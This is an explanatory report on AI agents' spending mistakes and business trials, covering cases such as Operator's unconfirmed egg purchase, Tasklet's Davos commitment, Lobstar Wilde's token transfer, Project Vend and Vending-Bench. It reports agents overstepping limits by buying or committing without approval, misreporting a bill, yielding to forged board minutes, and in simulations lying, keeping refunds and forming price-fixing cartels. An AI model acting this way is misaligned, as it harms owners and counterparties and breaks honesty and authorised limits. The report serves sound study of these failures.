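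A model update can change many agents' behaviour at once without any action by their owners. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, shopping agents using the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row of a page to those in the top row. A bias like this might cost each owner so little that none would be likely to notice it.

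Using several different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The size of the effect may differ between exam questions and purchases.

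Shared errors also make one agent less reliable as a supervisor of another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single unusual input can make every agent on the same model fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in a simulated market, ten agents using one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters and were no more accurate as a group than a single agent. If the supervisor in the worked example shared the buyer's model, it might check every hour and miss the buyer's error each time. In that case, the owner should calculate exposure over the time until the next human check.

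## Documented spending mistakes by AI agents

An owner can compare such estimates with cases in which an agent spent money, or committed its owner to spending it, against the owner's wishes. Press reports repeatedly cite six cases from 2025 and 2026. In most of them, the largest amount reported is well above the loss the evidence supports.

| Case | Largest amount reported | Cost that the evidence supports | Recovery |
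|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator buys eggs (2025) | $31.43 | $31.43 | No refund reported |
| A Tasklet agent arranges a place at Davos (January 2026) | About $31,000 | About $4,600 to attend, some of which the owner might have paid anyway | He never paid the larger sum |
| Lobstar Wilde gives away its tokens (February 2026) | $441,000 | Tokens that the recipient sold for about $40,000 | None |
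| An agent rents cloud machines (May 2026) | $6,531 | $1,894 | Amazon cancelled the rest |
| Cass tries to buy paperclips (reported May 2026) | "Hundreds of dollars" | Over $100 in fees | No refund reported |
| Meta's Muse agrees to sell a keyboard (September 2026) | $600 | No money | Nothing to recover |

The causes differ, and a precaution that would have prevented one of these mistakes would often have done nothing about the next.

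### A confirmation step that failed

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes using Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI offered as a preview to subscribers paying $200 a month. He gave it his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to several grocery delivery services so it could compare prices, but didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

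Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to see the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, a delivery service. He then walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his card's app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask the user before any purchase, and nothing else prevented the agent from charging the saved cards. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The wording implies that this wasn't the only failure. OpenAI also promised to get better at detecting ambiguous situations in which the model should ask, which suggests that the model at least partly decided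 when to ask.

This is the best documented of the six cases, because the buyer published an itemised bill and the company admitted the fault. Fowler doesn't mention a refund. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. The alert that revealed the mistake came from the card company, which had no connection with the agent.

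### A goal read too broadly

Fowler's agent made a purchase when he had asked only for a search, so his case is partly one of an agent going beyond its task. The clearest example of that involves no payment by the agent. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, and went to bed. Overnight, the agent, which ran on the office automation service Tasklet, looked up people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning, it had secured a slot by agreeing to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), according to The Star's *AI agents*, a reprint of a New York Times article.

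Later retellings leave it unclear whether Heyneman paid the sponsorship fee. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a $30,000 fee that he couldn't afford. The original article, which CBS cites, is based on Heyneman's own account and largely settles the question. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend. So the agent had agreed to the sponsorship fee, but Heyneman didn't pay it. It is debatable whether the €4,000 counts as a loss, since he wanted to go to Davos and might have had to pay something anyway.

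The agent did not need a card to make a commitment that the other side expected Heyneman to honour. Being able to message strangers in his name was enough, so a cap on payments would not have prevented it.

The New York Times reported that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that conflicting instructions in a prompt can lead an agent to make this kind of mistake. Both accounts may be true. If Heyneman asked for a slot but also told the agent not to spend money, and every available slot cost money, the agent could not follow both instructions and should have stopped to ask. Neither article reproduces the prompt or the messages, so readers can't tell whether the agent ignored a clear limit or misread a vague one.

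### Lost memory or a wrong unit

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. He gave it a wallet containing $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana network's cryptocurrency, and the goal of turning this into $1 million. "Told him make no mistakes," he wrote in a post that HODL FM reproduces. The agent also had its own X account, where strangers could talk to it.

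Some of those strangers launched a cryptocurrency called LOBSTAR and assigned the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of it to people who asked for help. On 22 February 2026, a user called treasure David claimed that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, worth a little over $300, for treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of 52,439,283 LOBSTAR tokens.

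There are two explanations of the error. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, reports a theory among onlookers that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the decimal point wrong by three places. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives Pash's own explanation, which is that the agent had lost track of its holdings. The agent's previous session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash prevented the software from saving the agent's recent memory. After a restart, the agent still had the files that described its personality and habits, but no record of the tokens already in its wallet. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR for the gift, checked the balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them all.

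Pash's account fits the numbers better. The agent sent its entire balance, and a thousandfold error would produce that figure only if the intended gift happened to be one thousandth of the balance. It seems more likely that somebody worked backwards from the total to get 52,439. Pash is still the only witness to what happened inside the agent, and some traders wondered whether it was all a publicity stunt. The transfer itself is publicly recorded on the Solana network.

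Reports differ on the value of the transfer. SolanaFloor puts it at about $441,000, while ForkLog and Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* put it at about $250,000. The lower figure matches the quarter of a million dollars mentioned in a post by the agent, which is hardly an independent valuation. The reports agree on the number of tokens, so they must be using different prices, which is unsurprising for a currency a few days old. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* rightly calls its figure a value "on paper".

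Nobody could have sold the tokens for either sum that day, because there weren't enough buyers at the quoted price. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for around $40,000. A more patient seller might have got more, but $40,000 is the only figure from an actual sale. Pash had paid nothing for the tokens, which strangers had given the agent, and the transfer did not include the SOL he had put in.

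Finance Magnates found no indication that anyone had reversed the payment. The wallet's balance still recovered, because the publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR and the agent received a share of the fees. It had reportedly passed $300,000 by the end of the weekend. An owner whose agent gives away ordinary savings can't expect such a recovery.

The cause is disputed, but a wallet limit of, say, $500 per transfer would have stopped the payment under either explanation.

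### Metered services without a cap

On 9 May 2026, an agent asked the volunteers behind DN42, a hobby network where people practise running internet infrastructure, to register it as a member. It said its user, JertLinc, wanted it to "create an index of the network" and had given it a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing service. Lan Tian, a DN42 participant, published the exchange four days later in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026).

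Later on 9 May, the agent proposed to scan a block of internet addresses every hour, at 100 gigabits per second, and started five large AWS machines for the job, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026). The plan was impossible because the block contains 2^120 addresses. Checking a billion of them every second would take about 4 × 10^19 years. AWS charges for machines and traffic whether or not the job can finish.

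The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, though the operator is the only source for the reduction. The agent's messages are well documented because it posted them on DN42's own site, but the instruction it was given is known only from its paraphrase, and JertLinc may never have asked for a scan on that scale. One DN42 participant thought the first message didn't read like an agent's and suspected a scam. Lan Tian also writes about wasting the agent's outgoing AWS traffic, so outsiders may have caused some of the bill.

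The agent in that case chose to rent the machines, but Cass, an agent that the British mathematician Hannah Fry built with two software specialists, ran up a bill just by operating. The Register reported on the experiment on 5 May 2026 (*Brit mathematician lets AI agent loose with credit card*, 2026), and Fry published a video about it. She gave Cass a working credit card and asked it to buy 50 paperclips at the best price. Shops' bot checks blocked every attempt, but Cass kept trying and spent over $100 on language model fees, according to de Boer in *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly*.

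*A Postscript about Claude Mythos* summarises the mechanism Fry describes in the video. The agent captures the screen, gets the next step from a language model, carries it out, and repeats this dozens of times a minute until the task is done. Because use of the model is metered, a task that can't succeed keeps adding to the bill until someone stops it.

Fry's closing verdict, as quoted in PulseAugur's *AI agent with credit card fails, leaks passwords, and wastes money*, was that Cass had "spent hundreds of dollars on paper clips". Taken literally, this conflicts with the other accounts, which agree that the purchase failed and put the fees at over $100. She may have been rounding up for effect or including other costs. The safer reading is that she lost at least $100 in fees and paid nothing to any paperclip seller. A limit on purchases wouldn't have reduced the loss, because Cass never completed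 one. (Cass also gave its passwords to a caller, who was Fry under another name.)

### Companies' bills for running agents

Companies have had similar bills much larger than Fry's. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend of coding with Anthropic's Claude had cost $1,000. He had set his prepaid balance to refill with $1,000 from a card whenever it ran out. Many of his employees have spending limits, but he does not. He complained that Claude has no button for disputing a charge or requesting a refund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*).

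Jenkins blames the cost partly on the agent's mistakes and partly on his own habit of chatting with it until the project had drifted somewhere he didn't want. The agent didn't decide to buy anything; Jenkins had agreed in advance to pay for whatever it used. Because the account refilled automatically from his card, the charges could reach the card's limit rather than stopping at the $1,000 in the account.

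Lichtenberg also repeats reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding within four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in a single month after giving staff access without usage caps. He doesn't say where either figure comes from. Even if both are right, they describe staff using a service more than planned, which can happen without any agent making a mistake. The research firm Gartner estimates that agents use between 5 and 30 times as much text per task as a standard chatbot exchange, so a budget based on chatbot use would run out early even if every agent worked perfectly.

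The same goes for a survey by the security company WitnessAI, in which 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. That is useful to a finance department, but it doesn't show how often agents buy the wrong thing. These figures don't belong in a total of agents' spending mistakes because they would be far larger than everything else in it. Amazon's figure for one month would be more than a thousand times the highest valuation of the Lobstar Wilde transfer.

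### A permission setting the owner misunderstood

Matt Robb, a Canadian technology YouTuber, let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. On 27 September 2026, he posted that it had told people his address and "agreed a lowball price" for a keyboard, and that he only found out late that night. Daily Pakistan's *AI Agents 'Out of Control' as Meta AI Muse sells Item* reproduces the post.

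Robb also posted screenshots, which NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* uses to reconstruct the evening. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left a negative rating.

Mint reports that Muse had accepted an offer of $600, but this is almost certainly not the price of the keyboard. Robb's screenshots show it listed for CA$15, so $600 would not have been a lowball offer. Daily Pakistan gives the agreed price as $10, which fits Robb's description. The $600 may come from a price display error that Mint also mentions, without saying which price was affected. The buyer left without the keyboard, so no money changed hands. Robb got a bad rating and lost the privacy of his address, which he can't get back.

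The first reports described this as an agent acting without permission. David Singleton of Meta's Muse team publicly doubted that, saying the company had looked into similar complaints and found that Muse was following directions. Mint later reported that Robb had discovered the cause himself. When Muse asked for permission, he had chosen "Always", thinking it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta maintained that Muse had not breached any privacy controls, but said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

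So the permission step worked as Meta had designed it, unlike Operator's, and a more accurate model would not have helped. Robb had granted more authority than he realized. "Always" sets no minimum price, expiry date or rule about who may learn the seller's address. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes a gap between approving a task and approving each action within it. Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Accepting an offer as a seller is not a purchase, so a user could reasonably be unsure whether that rule covers it.

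The evidence is Robb's screenshots and the company's statements, which now agree about the setting. Neither shows why Muse gave out the address. Finding out would require a log of Muse's actions.

### Stories that nobody can trace

Some of the most striking stories about agents' purchases have no source that a reader can check. In *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, a post on a site for programmers, Sujith claims that an agent spent $8,000 on a tutorial. He calls the report "confirmed", but cites only a "Reddit Developer Forum", without a link, and quotes an unnamed developer. He doesn't name the seller or show a receipt.

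The details also change within the post. The title refers to one tutorial, but the text describes ten courses at between $600 and $1,200 each. In one place, the user asked the agent to find learning resources, and in another, to find courses and enrol in the top-rated ones. Under the second version, the agent arguably followed its instructions and made no mistake. The story is plausible, since an agent with a saved card could do this, but it can't support any conclusion about how agents behave or how much they cost their owners.

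Another doubtful claim about a real event is that the DN42 agent bankrupted its operator. The claim appears in Lan Tian's title, where it seems to be a joke or an exaggeration, especially since the bill was reduced to $1,894. *The AI Sent to Work Alone Returns with a $6,500 Bill*, a retelling that credits its commentary to an "AI Reporter", presents the bankruptcy as fact and omits the reduction. It also says the operator failed to step in, although the operator switched the agent off after a day.

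Companies that sell safeguards have a commercial interest in retelling these incidents. One of them, MolTrust, attributes the Lobstar Wilde transfer to code that confused the recipient's address with the amount. That explanation contradicts the developer's account and doesn't match the onlookers' theory.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

Databases of AI incidents make such cases easier to find, but their entries are only as reliable as their sources. The AI Incident Database's entry on Operator relies on a single good source, Fowler's article, and adds no independent confirmation. The OECD's incident monitor labels its summaries as AI-generated. Its summary for *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the Lobstar Wilde transfer to a misread request and gives the value as $441,000, but Pash blamed lost memory, and the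 recipient got a tenth of that sum. Tallies of causes or losses based on entries like this one would be wrong.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a database of incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. According to Mint, it contained 44 incidents by May 2026, including cases of overreach and attempts to avoid detection. Spending mistakes are a different category. Lobstar Wilde's error about its own balance and Muse's use of a permission that Robb had granted might not qualify for the database, and many incidents that do qualify may not involve money.

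Collections like these can show that a type of failure happens, and sometimes how it happens. One good case is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always works. Fowler's egg purchase, for example, showed that Operator's confirmations could fail. The details can also help an owner decide what to test before giving an agent a payment card.

Such collections of incidents can't give an error rate without a count of successful tasks. Forty-four incidents in 100,000 tasks would be about one in 2,300, but in 100 million tasks, about one in 2.3 million. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley whom the New York Times interviewed alongside Heyneman, uses an agent to pay his parking tickets, but no database has an entry for a ticket paid correctly. Without a count of tasks, a growing number of recorded incidents could mean that agents are getting worse, that more people are using them, or that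 journalists have become more interested.

The list of known incidents is also incomplete. Fowler, Fry and Robb all had an audience before their agents went wrong. Someone whose agent pays $6 too much for delivery may not notice, and is unlikely to report it publicly. Companies have little reason to publicise their own agents' mistakes.

Researchers from a group called T54, quoted in Fortune (2026), argue that users "rationally limit AI delegation to low-risk tasks" because they have no way to cap their losses. If so, the sums in most of these cases are small partly because the owners gave their agents access to little money, and the same agents could lose far more with larger accounts.

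Only someone who sees all the transactions, such as a payment company or an agent's provider, could calculate a real error rate. OpenAI could presumably have counted how many of Operator's purchases went through without confirmation, but it gave Fowler no number, saying only that this happened "occasionally".

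## What happened when agents were given a business or a budget to run

When an agent runs a whole business, the accounts record both its good and bad purchases. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, have run trials of this kind since early 2025, first with an office fridge and later in other workplaces. Andon Labs has since opened a shop and a café, and also runs simulated businesses, in which an agent can go bankrupt without anyone losing money.

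### A shop in Anthropic's office

In the first phase of Project Vend, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic, the agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Its emails to wholesalers went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

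In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of the instructions for the agent, Claudius, which told it to make a profit, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and advised it not to order much more than the machine and the stockroom could hold. That advice limits quantities but not prices. Tungsten cubes take up little room but cost a lot, and they became popular after an employee asked for one as a joke. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Anthropic charts the shop's value over time but doesn't state the total loss in its text.

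Claudius often quoted prices without looking up its costs. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and it gave away goods from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering the codes, but it resumed within days. It also missed profitable opportunities, such as an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15.

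For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. A spending cap wouldn't prevent this, because it limits only the money going out. Anthropic doesn't report that any payments were lost, but a business with real customers would want software to supply the payment details, so the model never has to write them out.

### New models, procedures and a "CEO"

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could create payment links, so customers could pay before it ordered anything for them. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase.

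Anthropic counts among the most effective changes a simple requirement that Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes became realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. The shop then gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. On a $12 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $3, while a refund costs it the full $12. Anthropic concludes that the business may have become profitable despite Cash's involvement.

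Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Its arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message, Cash listed a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Neither agent was good at recognising legal limits. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the difference, which would be $260 if the price doubled and had no upper limit. The agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

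### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try both versions for three weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval.

Joanna Stern ran the trial for the newspaper and described it in an article republished by To Vima. The first version of the agent, Claudius, ran on Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and Claudius declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and the agent set every price to zero.

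Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or nothing enforced the limit. Stern writes that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, while the headline that Slashdot repeats refers to hundreds of dollars. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference.

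After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. The new pair refused to cut prices until a journalist produced a forged company document and fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Cash accepted this, and everything became free again.

### How much the customers explain

The second version mostly made money in Anthropic's offices but gave its stock away in the newsroom, so the customers probably explain much of the difference. Stern's first week is further evidence of this, because the agent behaved well with a few colleagues and badly with seventy. But seventy people also send more messages, and Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulated text might have made it harder for the model to keep track of its instructions. If so, a busy shop with honest customers could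 have some of the same trouble.

Claudius made some mistakes without being tricked, such as ignoring the $100 offer and selling without checking its costs. Anthropic's own staff also tried hard to exploit the agent. They had begun to tire of asking for discounts by the second phase, so some of the improvement between the phases may have come from the customers as well as from the models and procedures.

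None of these trials used the same customers with one change at a time, so they can't give a percentage. A shop open to strangers should still expect some customers like the journalists, since asking for free goods costs nothing. (The next section covers deliberate attacks on agents.)

### A simulated year of business

Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of Andon Labs' test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent buys stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest), and handles late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

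In *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of fees. The fees total $730 over the year-long run, so an agent that sells nothing can't survive. Payments are irreversible. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, far more than a typical shopping errand.

Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, more than five times Opus 5's average, but no person has earned that much in the test.

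Newer models don't always score higher. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes that model as a regression in performance but an improvement in conduct.

### Lying and price fixing for profit

The way the high-scoring models behaved is a reason not to choose one by its balance alone. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote from a rival, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

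Andon Labs studies how agents compete in Vending-Bench Arena, where they run neighbouring vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 came first with $11,182, but that looks like a mix-up with its solo score, which TechFeed lists separately.

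All three models joined price agreements and broke some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes and paid customers only $8.54 across six runs. It identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway, such as dividing up products or setting price floors.

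These results partly reflect the test's design. The instructions emphasise profit, the score measures only profit, and a model may treat a simulation as a game in which bluffing is fair. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct if Anthropic's tests covered situations with less pressure to make money.

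It is also unclear how much the agents earned from misconduct. Opus 4.8 behaved better and made less, which suggests a trade-off, but GPT-5.6 Sol won the July round despite breaking far fewer truces than Opus 5. A real business that joined a cartel could face lawsuits and fines long after the sales had improved its balance. Most owners also give their agents some profit target, so they should read a sample of the agent's messages to suppliers and competitors as well as its accounts.

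### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs' early real-world trials used vending machines in offices. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven by then, and agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee.

In April 2026, the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Luna also had a company card and found painters for the shop on Yelp. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) adds that Luna handles hiring, pricing and supplier relations.

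In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona bought the coffee, set prices, hired staff, handled the accounts and applied for food permits.

| Trial | Money within reach | What the agent decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom shop, 2025 | $1,000, with up to $80 per purchase before approval | Stock and prices | Received and shelved the goods |
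| Andon Market, 2026 | $100,000 and a company card | Stock, prices, contractors, whom to hire | Signed the three-year lease; Andon Labs employs the staff |
| Andon Café, 2026 | A budget with less than $5,000 left by early May | Supplies, prices, whom to hire, permit applications | Made and served the coffee |

Andon Labs, rather than its agent Luna, made the largest commitment in the San Francisco trial. The company's founders signed the lease, and Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers have contracts with the company and guaranteed pay. These terms protect the workers if Luna runs out of money. They also mean the company could lose more than Luna's $100,000 budget, because rent and wages continue after the budget is gone.

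Both agents bought things their businesses didn't need. Luna's main excess was candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and KTVU also mentions errors in the staff schedule. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

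An order for 120 eggs would pass almost any spending cap because its price is ordinary. Only someone who knows the kitchen would see the mistake. A rule requiring the baristas to confirm each new ingredient would have caught both orders.

Some of Mona's mistakes also took up other people's time, which doesn't appear in the café's accounts. It applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*.

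The early financial results were poor. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports sales of more than $5,700 between mid-April and early May, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Some of the money spent presumably went to opening the café rather than to losses caused by the agent. In San Francisco, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU this was unlikely.

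### Agents that bargain for people

An agent can spend a budget for a person without running a business. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then bargained on Slack and closed deals without asking the employees they represented.

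The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, an average of about $22 each. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had correctly inferred his taste but hadn't learned from the interview what he owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times. People exchanged goods in only one run, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two others, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Random assignment makes those two runs better evidence about the effect of the model than a comparison between the two phases of Project Vend.

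Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the seller's asking price.

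People with the weaker model, Haiku, hardly noticed the difference. Haiku users rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 and Opus users at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is the fairest score. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A customer's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent got a good price.

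The participants were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, which probably discouraged unfair dealing. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated every participant, in markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked about prices and amenities, received offers and paid.

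A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements. Bansal and colleagues set that value at twice the average price of the items and subtracted what the agent paid. If a meal costs $10 on average, buying one for $10 from a restaurant that meets every requirement counts as a gain of $10. Buying a $9 meal from a restaurant without the required outdoor seating counts as a loss of $9. "Consumer welfare" is the total of these gains and losses.

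When the software gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they could see.

The models also favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. A restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by lowering its prices. Customers' agents could avoid some of this with a simple procedure, such as waiting for three offers before paying, though Bansal and colleagues didn't test one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers better.

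### What better models and procedures changed

Better models clearly make more money in Vending-Bench and get better prices in Project Deal, where the other conditions stayed much the same. The evidence on honesty is mixed, since Opus 5 earned the highest solo score but also broke the most truces. A model that improves in one respect may not improve in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate in Magentic Marketplace, yet in some conditions it accepted the first offer every time. It also gave in to the forged board minutes in the newsroom. The journalist there could keep adapting her story, whereas the marketplace tested fixed sales texts.

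Procedures had the clearest effect on ordinary mistakes. Claudius had a habit of selling at a loss, which Anthropic addressed by displaying the cost of each item and requiring research before quoting a price. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so readers can't tell from the accounts how much each change contributed. A second agent that supervised Claudius helped less than its title suggested. Anthropic had more success with an agent that took over custom merchandise while Claudius sold food and drink.

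### What a profitable average can hide

A business can make a profit almost every week and still lose money overall. If an agent earns $100 a week for 49 weeks and loses $6,000 in the fiftieth, its owner is $1,100 worse off, even though the accounts after 49 weeks would have shown only profits.

Vending-Bench's scores have a similar limitation, because averaging five runs hides how much they vary. Opus 5's score of about $11,200 could come from five runs that each end with $11,200, or from four that each end with $14,000 and one that ends with nothing. An owner would have good reason to prefer the first pattern. Five runs are also too few to reliably find rare disasters. If one simulated year in twenty ended in ruin, five runs would miss it 77% of the time.

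Project Vend's accounts also leave out the losses that several bad decisions would have caused if people hadn't stopped them. The onion contract, for example, doesn't appear as a loss because a colleague happened to know the law. An owner who tests an agent under supervision should record each blocked decision and estimate what it would have cost, or the accounts will make the agent look safer than it would be without supervision.

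## How outsiders turn an agent's authority against its owner

The journalists who got free goods from Claudius did so by talking to the agent, which could set prices. They never had access to the shop's accounts. Any agent that reads text from outsiders has a similar weakness, because someone who can influence its decisions doesn't need to steal a password to use the powers its owner has granted it.

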